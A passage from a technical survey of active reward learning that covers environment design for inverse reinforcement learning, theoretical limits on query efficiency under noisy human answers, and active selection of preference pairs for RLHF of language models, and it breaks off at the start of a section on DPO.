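| 5 | 0.375 | gambles | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.625 | gambles | 0.5 to 0.625 |

After five environments, the midpoints of the two ranges are within about 0.06 of the true values. Each environment tested C and D at the same time, and could have tested any number of other states too, so the method needs only $O(\log(d/\epsilon))$ environments to find $d$ rewards to within $\epsilon$. With 1,024 states, ten environments are enough to find the best and worst states, and six more determine all the other rewards to within 1 per cent of the scale.

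The expert's work grows much faster, because the learner has to see what the expert would do in all 1,024 states of each environment. The expert must also never make a mistake. Hardly any real environment would let the learner send a person to any place with any probability. Amin and Singh consider this much control unrealistic, so they also developed a method for a learner that must choose from a limited set of environments.

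### Choosing from a limited set

In the restricted setting, the learner keeps a consistent set $C$ and prefers environments that will remove a large volume from it. It doesn't know which policy it will observe, so it assumes the least helpful one. For each environment $E$, it considers every reward function in $C$ and every policy that would be optimal for it, and finds the smallest volume that any of these policies would remove. It then selects the environment where this smallest volume is largest:

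$$E^* = \arg\max_E \; \min_{r \in C}\; \min_{\pi \in \mathrm{OPT}(E,r)} \big[\mathrm{Vol}(C) - \mathrm{Vol}(C \cap K(E,\pi))\big]$$

Here $\mathrm{OPT}(E,r)$ is the set of policies that are optimal in $E$ under reward $r$, and $K(E,\pi)$ is the set of reward functions that make $\pi$ optimal in $E$.

Because the removed volume has diminishing returns, this greedy rule is guaranteed to approach the result of the best possible strategy. If the best strategy is sure to remove a certain volume with $n$ environments, the greedy rule comes within $\epsilon$ of removing that volume after $n \ln(V/\epsilon)$ environments, where $V$ is the initial volume. For an $\epsilon$ of 1 per cent of $V$, that is about 4.6 times as many environments as the best strategy uses. The guarantee assumes that the learner computes the score exactly, which is not feasible in practice. In their experiments, Amin and Singh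 compared ten random mazes per round and estimated the volumes from 1,000 sampled reward functions.

Amin and Singh tested the greedy rule on a 10-by-10 board where one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The learner could build walls to make mazes, and it saw the agent's complete policy in each one. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any cell's estimated reward averaged 0.27 over 20 simulations. The better of two methods that picked mazes at random averaged 0.97, which the greedy rule had reached after 16 mazes. A learner with an error of 0.97 can hardly tell a cell worth 1 from an empty one. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, probably because more mazes of the kind they tended to generate added no information about the rewards. With a single maze, the error was above 5, even for the best of 100 random mazes and the best settings Amin and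 Singh could find in hindsight.

### Changing the task instead of the dynamics

The learner may also be able to change what the expert is trying to achieve. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) divides the reward into a part that a person cares about in every task, such as courtesy towards other drivers, and a known part specific to the task, such as a reward for parking the car. In every state, the learner lets the expert choose between staying there and moving to a fixed reference state. It then varies the known reward for staying to find the value at which the expert's choice changes.

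A binary search on all the states at once takes $O(\log(1/\epsilon))$ demonstrations, however many states there are. The known rewards also fix the scale of the person's own reward function, so only an added constant remains unknown.

If the learner cannot choose its tasks, it may never identify the reward function, but it can limit its mistakes. For each task it proposes a policy, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy is more than $\epsilon$ worse than the best one. Amin and colleagues prove that, with $d$ unknown rewards, their method makes at most $O(d^2 \log(d/\epsilon))$ mistakes. They also show that, in the worst case, the number of mistakes must grow at least in proportion to $d \log(1/\epsilon)$. If the same task recurs, the learner finds out nothing new, but it doesn't need to because it can copy the demonstration it has already seen.

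### Looking for environments where the learner would do badly

These methods assume an expert who makes no mistakes. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a posterior instead of a consistent set, so the expert can be Boltzmann-rational. Their learner chooses the environment in which it would currently expect the most regret:

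$$\max_E \; \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{r \mid D}\Big[\max_{\pi'} V_E^{\pi'}(r) - V_E^{\pi}(r)\Big]$$

where $V_E^{\pi}(r)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $E$. The learner may use the best policy it can find for $E$ given what it knows. If its expected regret is still high, the reward functions that remain plausible call for different behaviour in $E$, and a demonstration there should help to distinguish them.

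A maze with three goals and several strips of lava illustrates the method. In a fixed maze, the expert always walks to the nearest goal, so the learner never finds out about the other two. When the learner could move the obstacles, it located all three goals and most of the lava after three mazes, with two demonstrations in each. Three randomly generated mazes were not enough to find all the goals.

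On larger problems, the advantage over random choice was less consistent. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested a neural-network version on four simulated control tasks and scored the learner in altered environments where it had never seen the expert. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert, actively chosen environments led to a score of 71 in a continuous maze, compared with 53 for randomly chosen environments and 52 for a single environment. For a swimming robot, the scores were 69, 53 and 44. For a hopping robot and a running one, random choice scored slightly higher than active choice, but within the margin of error. Both methods did much better than a single environment, so the benefit on these two tasks came from seeing several environments.

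### Curvature as a measure of information

Environment design came with no guarantee about how quickly the learned reward would improve. Victor Villin, who co-invented environment design, and new colleagues provided such a guarantee for a related method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In each round, the learner picks one set of dynamics from a fixed list, and the expert gives one or more demonstrations under it. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights $\theta$. The goal is to learn a reward function that transfers, meaning that an agent can use it to plan well under any of the dynamics. The transfer error is the agent's regret under the dynamics it handles worst.

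For dynamics $P$, let $V_P(\theta)$ be the best value the expert can achieve if its weights are $\theta$. The information that $P$ provides is the curvature of this function, which is its matrix of second derivatives:

$$H_P(\theta) = \nabla^2_\theta V_P(\theta)$$

Suppose the weight of one feature gradually increases. If the expert did not change its behaviour, it would keep collecting the same amount of the feature, and the value would rise in a straight line, with no curvature. Demonstrations cannot reveal a weight that has no effect on behaviour. If the expert adapted to collect more of the feature, the value would rise faster and faster. Stronger curvature therefore means that behaviour is more sensitive to the weight, so the learner needs fewer demonstrations to estimate it.

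In the simplest case, an expert with $\beta = 1$ makes one choice between a cell worth $w$ and a cell worth nothing. The 
value of this choice, including the bonus for varied choices, is $\log(e^w + 1)$. Its curvature, or second derivative with respect to $w$, is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the expert chooses the cell worth $w$. The curvature is 0.25 at $w = 0$ and 0.007 at $w = 5$, where the expert chooses that cell more than 99 per cent of the time. If a wall forces the expert into the cell, the curvature is zero.

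The learner adds up the curvature matrices from all rounds so far to get its accumulated information $H_k$. It then scores each of the available dynamics by how much information it would provide in relation to what the learner already has:

$$g_k(P) = \max_u \frac{u^\top H_P\,u}{u^\top H_k\,u}$$

where $u$ ranges over the combinations of weights that the available dynamics can reveal. Suppose the learner has accumulated 10 units of information about mud and 0.5 about water. One maze would provide 2 more units about mud and none about water, which gives it a score of 0.2. Another would provide 0.1 about mud and 0.4 about water, for a score of 0.8. The learner chooses the second maze, although it provides less information in total.

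The experiments use a variant of this score that uses all combinations of weights instead of only the most promising one. If the posterior is Gaussian, this variant is proportional to the expected drop in entropy, so it ranks the dynamics in the same order as information gain.

### The warm-up and active phases

The curvature depends on the expert's true weights, so the learner can only compute it from an estimate. An early estimate may be too poor to show which dynamics are informative. The method therefore has two phases:

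1. In the warm-up phase, the learner goes through the available dynamics in turn, until it has enough information about even the least-known combination of weights.
2. In the active phase, it estimates the weights from all the demonstrations so far, computes the curvature of each of the dynamics at that estimate, and requests a demonstration under the dynamics with the highest score. It repeats this after every round.

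Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the regret under dynamics $P$ is at most about $g_k(P)$ multiplied by a measure of the remaining error in the weights. Choosing the dynamics with the highest score drives all the scores down in inverse proportion to the number of active rounds. After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, the result is

$$\text{transfer error} = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{d_\star\,d_U}{n\,m}\right)$$

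where $\tilde{O}$ leaves out logarithmic factors, $d_U$ is the number of independent combinations of weights that the available dynamics can reveal, and $d_\star$ is a similar quantity that also reflects the noise in the demonstrations. Doubling the number of rounds roughly halves this bound. The error in the weights themselves falls more slowly, with the square root of the number of demonstrations, but near the true weights the regret is proportional to the square of that error.

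The number of available dynamics affects the length of the warm-up but does not appear in the bound. If a learner instead keeps cycling through the dynamics, the same analysis gives a bound with the number of dynamics in place of $d_U$. If only one of 100 environments is informative, 99 per cent of that learner's demonstrations come from uninformative ones.

The guarantee holds if the warm-up takes at most half the rounds, the number of demonstrations per round is not too large, and the learner knows $\beta$. If the expert behaves as though it had slightly different weights, the bound gains a term proportional to the expert's regret, and further demonstrations cannot remove this term.

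### What the available environments leave out

An agent may later have to act under dynamics that were not on the learner's list. For this case the bound has a second term:

$$\text{regret under } P = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{d_\star\,d_U}{n\,m}\right) + O\big(g_\perp(P)\,B^2\big)$$

Here $B$ is an upper limit on the size of the weights, and $g_\perp(P)$ is the curvature of $P$ along combinations of weights that none of the available dynamics reveal. For example, if every maze on the list has the same locked room, the expert's behaviour cannot show how good or bad it is to be in that room. This doesn't matter while the room stays locked, but an agent may make a serious mistake in a new maze where the door is open. More demonstrations shrink the first term but not the second. Only a better list of environments can reduce the second term, and the active rule cannot change the list.

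### When active choice pays off

Villin and colleagues first tested the method on artificial problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 available dynamics. When a reward learned under any one of the dynamics transferred perfectly to the others, every method did about equally well, including methods that simply copy the expert. As the dynamics became more diverse, methods that learned from only one of them stopped improving. The active learner chose the dynamics almost equally often when they all differed from one another to a similar degree. Its advantage was largest when some dynamics were similar and others were not. In that case, it concentrated on the dynamics whose learned rewards transferred well to the rest, and on the one that differed most from all the others.

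After 100 demonstrations, they also measured the highest regret across 1,000 dynamics that the learner had never seen. The results are averages over 20 runs, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Evenly diverse list | Unevenly diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| All dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
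| IRL with one set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert's actions | 15.05 | 20.01 |

On the evenly diverse list, taking the dynamics in turn removed most of the regret, and active choice removed only a little more. On the unevenly diverse list, active choice from the start led to about a third less regret than taking the dynamics in turn. The remaining regret of 12.63 was still more than four times the regret on the evenly diverse list, so the list mattered more than the order in which the learner used it.

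In a further test, the learner could choose from 100 mazes, each with 49 cells and three goals. When it chose actively from the start, 20 demonstrations were enough to match the transfer error it reached after one demonstration in each of the 100 mazes in turn. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

The proof relies on the warm-up, but in these experiments the warm-up only slowed the learner down. On the unevenly diverse list, using a third of the demonstrations for it raised the final transfer error by about 15 per cent. The version without the warm-up therefore works best in practice, but it has no guarantee. All the experts were simulated, and the learner knew their $\beta$.

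About a third of the mazes were unsolvable because walls cut off all the goals, and the active learner often chose these. Unsolvable mazes can still be informative, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that they yield no information at all. If the expert can walk around, its behaviour shows whether it prefers any of the cells it can reach. When a Boltzmann-rational expert moves completely at random, the learner can infer that the reachable cells are all worth the same. Many reward functions would have led the expert to head for a particular cell, and its random walk is evidence against all of them. In the jail in the earlier gridworld, by contrast, the expert would have acted at random under any reward function.

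Using earlier demonstrations to choose later mazes also helped. When the learner instead planned the whole sequence of mazes before seeing any demonstrations, it did worse than when it took the mazes in turn.

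## How fast uncertainty can fall in theory

Amin and Singh's binary search over environments takes only a few more rounds for each extra digit of precision, while Villin and colleagues' bound on transfer error falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Most of this difference comes from how people make mistakes. If a person errs equally often on every question, uncertainty can shrink exponentially, but if they err more often when two options are close in value, progress slows as the learner nears the truth.

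### What one answer can tell

Suppose ten unknown weights each lie between 0 and 1, and the learner wants to place each one in an interval 0.01 wide. There are 100 intervals per weight and therefore $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, possible results. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possibilities, so the learner needs at least

$$\log_2 10^{20} = 10 \log_2 100 \approx 66$$

answers, even if the person never makes a mistake. A person who answers correctly 90 per cent of the time provides less than one bit per answer, because some of the answer's entropy comes from the mistakes:

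$$1 - H(0.1) = 1 - 0.47 = 0.53 \text{ bits}, \qquad \frac{66.4}{0.53} \approx 125 \text{ answers}$$

Engineers use the same formula for the capacity of a noisy telephone line. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) applies the analogy to a search along a line, where the unknown position is the message and each question is one use of the telephone line. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that no strategy for such a search can do much better on average unless it accepts some risk of a wrong result, and a 5 per cent risk saves only about 5 per cent of the questions.

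Questions with more possible answers can provide more information. If an expert picks one of five actions, the choice provides at most $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, so 29 perfect answers might be enough for the ten weights.

The number of weights also limits how fast the error can fall. Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, studied a search for the point in a $d$-dimensional space that represents a person's tastes. They proved that after $i$ comparisons, whatever the strategy,

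$$\text{mean squared error} \;\ge\; \frac{d\,2^{-2i/d}}{2\pi e}$$

if the point is equally likely to be anywhere in a cube with sides of length 1. The proof uses only the limit of one bit per answer, so it applies equally to reward weights. Halving the typical error lowers the squared error by a factor of four, which takes at least $d$ more answers. With ten weights, each halving costs at least ten questions.

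### When mistakes are equally likely on every question

Binary search still works if the person sometimes makes mistakes, as long as the learner never treats an answer as final. According to *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015), Horstein proposed asking each time whether the unknown number lies above the median of the posterior, and later research proved that the expected distance from the true value falls exponentially.

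If a weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the first question is whether it exceeds 0.5. After a "yes" that is 90 per cent reliable, the weight has a 0.9 probability of being in the upper half. The new median is 0.72, slightly below the 0.75 that an error-free search would try next. Each question splits the posterior evenly, so each answer provides 0.53 bits. Narrowing the range from 1 to 0.01 takes about 13 answers, and narrowing it further to 0.0001 takes about 13 more.

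The active IRL method by Melo and Lopes has a guarantee of this type. The learner starts with a finite list of $|\mathcal{H}|$ candidate policies, each the best policy for some reward function, and asks for the expert's action in states where the candidates disagree. If the expert's error rate stays below a known limit, the chance of settling on the wrong candidate after $t$ questions is at most

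$$|\mathcal{H}|\,(1-\lambda)^t, \qquad \text{so} \quad t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

questions bring it down to $\delta$. The rate $\lambda$ depends on the expert's reliability and on how well the available states separate the candidates. With two actions, a 10 per cent error rate and a learner that cautiously assumes 25 per cent, $\lambda$ is 0.1 at best. To find the right one of 1,000 candidates with 99 per cent certainty, 115 questions are then enough, and doubling the list adds only seven.

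Logarithmic growth helps less when the list of candidates is very long. If any policy is possible on a board with 100 cells and five actions, there are $5^{100}$ candidates. Identifying one of them takes 232 bits, so even an expert who never errs has to give 100 answers, one for each cell. Melo and Lopes point out that choosing queries actively brings a negligible improvement in this case, because an answer for one cell reveals nothing about any other.

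### When close decisions are less reliable

In the Bradley-Terry model, a person's answers are more reliable when the options differ more in reward. As the learner narrows down a weight, the remaining candidate values rank two options differently only when the options have nearly equal rewards, and the person's answers to those comparisons are close to random.

The effect is easy to calculate for one weight. Suppose route A keeps a robot $x$ metres further from a bystander than route B but takes longer. The delay has a known cost, and the unknown weight $w$ is the value of each extra metre. If $t$ is the weight at which the two routes would be equally good, the person prefers A with probability

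$$p = \sigma\big(\beta x\,(w - t)\big)$$

After $n$ answers to this question, the share in favour of A typically differs from $p$ by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A small change in $w$ changes $p$ by $\beta x\,p(1-p)$ times as much. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the typical error in the weight:

$$\text{error in } w \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{nJ}}, \qquad J = \beta^2x^2\,p(1-p) \;\le\; \frac{\beta^2x^2}{4}$$

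The quantity $J$ is the Fisher information of one answer, a measure of how sharply the answer's probability changes with the weight. It has a fixed upper limit, which the learner reaches by choosing $t$ so that $p = 0.5$. With $\beta = 1$ and routes at most 2 metres apart, that limit is 1, so the error after $n$ answers is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ at best, and halving it takes four times as many answers.

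| Precision | No mistakes | 10% mistakes on every question | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 7 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 13 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 19 | 1,000,000 |

The first two columns of answers give the minimum number needed for an interval of the given width, and the last gives the number at which the typical error reaches that size.

Each answer can still provide at most one bit, but the learner no longer gets close to that. Once the learner knows the weight to within about 0.1, the answer to a balanced question provides only about 0.007 bits.

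The formula also shows how little nearly identical options reveal. For two routes with balanced costs, $J = 1$ if they differ by 2 metres, but only $0.01$ if they differ by 0.2 metres.

If the person answers reliably, uncertainty can fall roughly exponentially at first. Canal and colleagues show that an evenly split question provides close to a full bit of information while the remaining uncertainty is large compared with the noise. If $\beta x$ were 200 instead of 2, the learner could roughly halve its range with each answer for the first seven or so questions, until the range was about 0.01, and would then enter the slow regime. A steep drop in uncertainty over the first few questions is therefore weak evidence of how many more are needed for high precision.

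Regret can fall faster than the error in the weights, at a rate of $1/n$, as in the results on chosen environments.

### What active choice can improve

When answers contain no errors, choosing the questions can make uncertainty fall exponentially with the number of questions. If the learner asks whether a weight between 0 and 1 lies above randomly chosen thresholds, the gap around the true value averages $2/(n+2)$ after $n$ questions. Shrinking it to 0.02 takes 98 random questions, but a learner that halves the remaining range each time needs only six. *Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals* (2014) proves a similar result for signals with many components, most of them zero. With standard yes-or-no measurements, the error can fall no faster than in inverse proportion to the number of measurements, but thresholds that depend on earlier answers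 can make it fall exponentially.

When answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, the error from random questions shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the number of questions $n$, and choosing questions actively typically improves only the constant factor. Mussmann and Liang (2018) worked out this constant for logistic regression in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*. Liu and colleagues explain that learning reward weights from comparisons is logistic regression on feature differences, so the result applies there too.

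Mussmann and Liang compare random examples with examples near the decision boundary, where $p$ is 0.5. The Fisher information is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at the boundary and lower on average for random examples. Let $\mathrm{Err}$ be the share of random examples on which even the best-fitting model predicts the wrong answer. If the data are symmetric and the model's probabilities are accurate, then with many labels

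$$\frac{1}{4\,\mathrm{Err}} \;<\; \frac{\text{random labels needed}}{\text{active labels needed}} \;<\; \frac{1}{2\,\mathrm{Err}}$$

Active choice reduces the number of labels by a factor of 2.5 to 5 if $\mathrm{Err}$ is 10 per cent, but by a factor of at most 1.7 if it is 30 per cent. It therefore helps most when most random questions have predictable answers, because random selection then wastes many questions on answers the learner could have guessed.

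The experiments fit this pattern. In a simulation with two heavily overlapping groups of data points, active selection never saved as much as 10 per cent of the labels. When the groups were further apart, it needed about 200 labels to match what random selection achieved with 1,000. On the study's real datasets where the final error was below 10 per cent, active selection was at least three times as efficient as random selection.

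### The best allocation of comparisons

A constant factor can still be large if the learner has to settle many comparisons and only a few of them are difficult. Zhao and Jun (2026) analyse this case for language models in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. The learner has a fixed list of response pairs and must predict the preferred response in every pair correctly, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Each pair has a vector $z$ of feature differences, and its margin $z \cdot \theta$ is the difference in reward under the true weights $\theta$. No margin is zero.

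Many earlier methods use one of two classical criteria from experimental design. D-optimal designs minimise the volume of the region of plausible weights, while G-optimal designs minimise the variance of the least certain prediction. Zhao and Jun object that both criteria depend only on how wide the confidence intervals are, not on where they lie. If the margin between two responses is between 1 and 5, its size is very uncertain, but it is clear which response is better. An interval from −0.3 to 0.5 is much narrower, but it includes zero, so either response could be better.

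Their own criterion divides the variance of each estimated margin by the square of the true margin:

$$\rho^* = \min_\lambda \max_z \frac{z^\top H_\lambda^{-1} z}{(z\cdot\theta)^2}, \qquad H_\lambda = \sum_z \lambda_z\,p_z(1-p_z)\,zz^\top$$

Here $\lambda_z$ is the share of questions about pair $z$, $p_z$ is the probability that the person prefers the first response, and $H_\lambda$ is the average Fisher information per answer. Roughly, $\rho^*$ is the number of answers after which the uncertainty about every margin is no larger than the margin itself. It is smaller for easier lists of pairs, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case.

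The learner does not know $\theta$, so Zhao and Jun's algorithm approximates the best allocation in rounds. After each round it sets aside the pairs whose preference is clear and aims for twice the precision on the rest. They prove that the number of labels is at most proportional to $\rho^*$, apart from logarithmic factors and the labels needed to get started.

They also prove a lower bound. If no margin is larger than $B$, any method that is reliable for every possible set of weights needs at least

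$$8\,\kappa_B\,\rho^*\,\ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}, \qquad \kappa_B = \sigma(B)\,\big(1-\sigma(B)\big)$$

labels on average. The gap between $\rho^*$ and the lower bound's main term is at most a factor of 2.8 if people agree with the better response no more than 95 per cent of the time ($B = 3$), and 19 if they agree up to 99.3 per cent of the time ($B = 5$).

For a single pair of responses, the lower bound on the number of answers needed rises steeply as the preference gets closer to a tie. If people prefer one response 55 per cent of the time, establishing this preference with 95 per cent confidence takes at least about 420 answers. If they prefer it 52.5 per cent of the time, which halves the margin, it takes at least about 1,700.

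The number of warm-up labels is a serious weakness of the guarantee. With 10 weights, 100 pairs and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires more than 2 million labels for the warm-up alone. After its main rounds, the algorithm must also repeat all the questions from them, because its confidence intervals are valid only if the choice of questions did not depend on the answers. In simulations, Zhao and Jun used a practical version with 75 warm-up labels for 15 weights.

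They also propose a simpler greedy rule, which selects the pair whose confidence interval would have to shrink most to exclude zero. They compare it with a G-optimal method on a problem with $d$ separate weights, where all but one equal 1 and the last is a small number $\epsilon$. The G-optimal method keeps querying all the weights almost equally often, so it needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ answers. The greedy rule stops querying the easy weights and needs only $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 weights and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 200 answers instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

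On a dataset of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic, the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences better than five alternatives. The D-optimal method learned quickly but then levelled off. A method that always asked about the pair with the smallest estimated margin started slowly and nearly caught up. When the learned rewards were used to pick the best of eight responses, the greedy rule's advantage was less certain, and some of its confidence intervals included zero. The theory assumes that the learner can settle a near-tie by asking again, which was impossible here because the dataset has one fixed label per pair.

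The criticism of classical designs applies only to this goal. Narrowing a wide interval that excludes zero is still useful when the learner must estimate the weights themselves or rank responses it has not seen yet.

### The guarantee for PAC-EIG

For demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational expert, Bajgar and colleagues proved the first bound on the number of queries an active learner needs to find a reliable policy. It applies to PAC-EIG, whose goal is a regret below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The argument has three steps:

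1. If no policy meets the goal yet, there is a state where the apprentice's action is worse than the best one by at least $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$, with probability at least $\delta/|S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of states.
2. The apprentice always takes the action most likely to be optimal, so with $|A|$ actions this action is also optimal with probability at least $1/|A|$. The expert would behave differently in the two cases, so watching the expert there provides some minimum amount of information.
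3. PAC-EIG's three-way labels for the apprentice's actions have finite entropy at the start. Dividing this entropy by the minimum gain per query limits the expected number of queries.

The minimum gain, in natural units of 1.44 bits, is

$$\mathrm{EIG}_{\min} = \frac{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\big)^2}{4\,|A|^2\,(|A|-1)^3\,|S|}$$

The initial entropy is at most $\ln 3 \cdot |S|\,|A|\,(|A|-1)$ in the same units, because each pair of actions in each state has one of three labels.

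Bajgar and colleagues' 10-by-10 board has 100 states and 5 actions, with $\beta = 4$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$. The initial entropy is at most 2,197 units and the minimum gain is $2.4 \times 10^{-10}$ units, so the bound is about $9 \times 10^{12}$ queries. Answering that many would take the expert 290,000 years at one answer per second. In the experiments, the occupancy-weighted version of PAC-EIG met the goal after about 50 queries. The theorem covers the unweighted version, which was slower, but that explains very little of the gap between the bound and the experimental result.

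Most of the difference comes from assuming the worst case for every query. The minimum gain assumes that the apprentice's action is only 0.01 points worse than the best one, so the expert picks the better action 4 per cent more often. On this board, rewards typically differ by several points. Raising the assumed gap to 1 point would make the bound about 600 times smaller. The proof also allows for the remaining 10 per cent chance of failure being spread evenly over all 100 states and the evidence being divided among the actions in the least helpful way.

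The initial entropy is also far too high. The proof treats 2,000 labels as independent, although they all depend on the same 100 rewards, and it covers every policy the apprentice might adopt. Bajgar and colleagues note that the learner usually narrows down the plausible policies quickly, and that the bound needs to count only the states an agent can reach within about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 10 steps here.

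They do not claim that the bound is tight. It is useful mainly because its proof shows that some query is always informative until the policy is good enough, so a learner using PAC-EIG cannot get stuck asking about a jail cell forever. As with Bradley-Terry comparisons, halving a small $\epsilon$ makes the bound about four times larger, because the expert's choices reveal less about actions that are closer in value.

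The one-bit argument from the start of this section gives a limit in the other direction, since fifty single-action answers with five options each carry at most 116 bits. Learning the best action in all 100 cells would take 232 bits if every combination of best actions were equally likely. The learner could succeed with less information because the agent started from only two cells and rarely visited much of the board.

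## What active selection saves in training language models

Robotics experiments that use comparisons usually collect a few dozen or a few hundred answers, whereas developers of language models may collect hundreds of thousands. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A developer who wants to collect fewer labels can choose which prompts to use, which pair of responses to show, or both. Developers usually pick the two responses at random.

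In 2026, one group reported a tenfold saving in labels, while another found it hard to improve on randomly chosen pairs. The groups used different baselines and selection rules, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

### Estimating uncertainty in a large reward model

A reward model for text is usually a language model with a new final part, called a head, that outputs one number instead of the next word. To estimate uncertainty, researchers attach many small heads to one large network and measure how much the heads disagree, rather than training an ensemble of whole networks.

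An epistemic neural network builds this into the model through an extra input, $z$, which selects one version of the prediction. "Epistemic" refers to uncertainty that more data could reduce. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 versions. Each adds the outputs of two small networks, one with random weights that never change and one that learns from the labels. The trained network learns to cancel out the random output for responses similar to those already labelled, so the versions agree on these but disagree on unfamiliar responses, where the random outputs remain. Together, these networks add less than 5 per cent to the size of a model with nine billion parameters.

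The learner scores two responses $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt $x$ by how much the versions differ about which one the annotator will choose:

$$\text{score}(y, y') = \mathrm{Var}_z\big[\,p(y \succ y' \mid x, z)\,\big]$$

The variance is high when the versions make confident but opposite predictions and zero when they all predict 50 per cent. This score therefore does not favour identical options, unlike volume removal. For predictions not too far from 50 per cent, the variance is nearly proportional to information gain, at about 2.9 bits per unit of variance.

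In one example, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. Among the pairs drawn from 16 responses, the lowest-scoring was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which give the same answer. The highest-scoring was "positive" and "Neutral", which gives the annotator a real choice because the answers differ.

All the versions share the same large network. If that network represents two different responses almost identically, every version will rate them as equal, and the learner will not detect its uncertainty about them. Asghari and colleagues suggest modelling uncertainty deeper in the network in future work.

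Heads can also disagree for reasons unrelated to missing data. Comparisons identify only differences in reward, so two heads may predict the same choices even though one gives every response 3 more points. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty by the spread of the heads' rewards themselves, so it adds a training penalty that keeps each head's rewards centred on zero. Another penalty keeps each head near its own random starting point, which stops them from all converging on the same answer.

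Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, need only one head. They fit a Gaussian around its trained parameters, using the curvature of the training loss to set the Gaussian's width in each direction. The head has about 512 parameters, so they can compute the curvature exactly.

### What the tenfold saving consists of

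Asghari and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, trained a version of the Gemma language model with nine billion parameters. They compared four ways of collecting and using labels:

- **Offline:** Collect all the labels on responses from the original model, train a reward model on them, then train the language model.
- **Periodic:** Repeat the offline process after every 25,600 labels, with new responses from the latest model.
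- **Online:** Update both models after every 64 labels. The current language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the annotator compares two of them picked at random.
- **Information-directed:** Train online, but have the annotator compare the two responses with the highest variance score.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed method matched what offline training achieved with 200,000. This tenfold saving includes the effects of two improvements that don't depend on which pair the annotator sees. The first is training online, which lets annotators judge the responses that the model currently writes. The second is a small positive constant that Asghari and colleagues added to every training signal, which prevented the collapse that tended to occur after a while in earlier online methods.

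Comparing the online and information-directed methods isolates the effect of query choice. The paper plots the gap between them but does not say how many labels it represents. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a review in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, notes that periodic and online training helped but did not match the active method. Query choice therefore contributed to the saving, but probably accounts for much less than a factor of ten.

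This comparison has few confounds. The information-directed method has larger heads, but larger heads did not improve the other methods. However, the language model also trains directly on each labelled pair, so choosing pairs that differ more in content changes both its training examples and what the reward model learns. The experiment cannot separate these two effects. It also does not measure how much the learner could save by choosing prompts, since none of the methods did so.

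The paper's 1,000-fold figure is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate after $n$ labels with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

using separate values of $a$ and $b$ for offline training and for the information-directed method. They then extended both curves until a million active labels matched a billion offline labels, which is 5,000 times as many as the offline experiment used. Together with the measured result at 20,000 labels, this implies that every tenfold increase in active labels is worth about a 150-fold increase offline. If it were worth only a 60-fold increase, the saving at a million labels would be about 200-fold. Small errors in the fitted curves therefore matter a great deal.

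The labels came from a simulator, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It computes a reward for each response and picks the preferred one at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so its errors follow exactly the pattern the learner assumes. The same simulator judged the final responses.

An earlier experiment by an overlapping team, reported in *Exploration at Scale using Epistemic Neural Networks* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), supports the claim that the choice of pairs matters. The experiment kept the language model fixed and updated only the reward model. With active selection, it took far fewer queries to reach high performance. The best rule was double Thompson sampling, which draws two versions of the reward at random and pairs the best response under one with the best response under the other. A rule that selected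 pairs only for the information they would provide did very well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because much of that information did not help to find better responses.

### A test in which random pairs did as well

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. The change in a response's probability since the start of this training then serves as an implicit reward:

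$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

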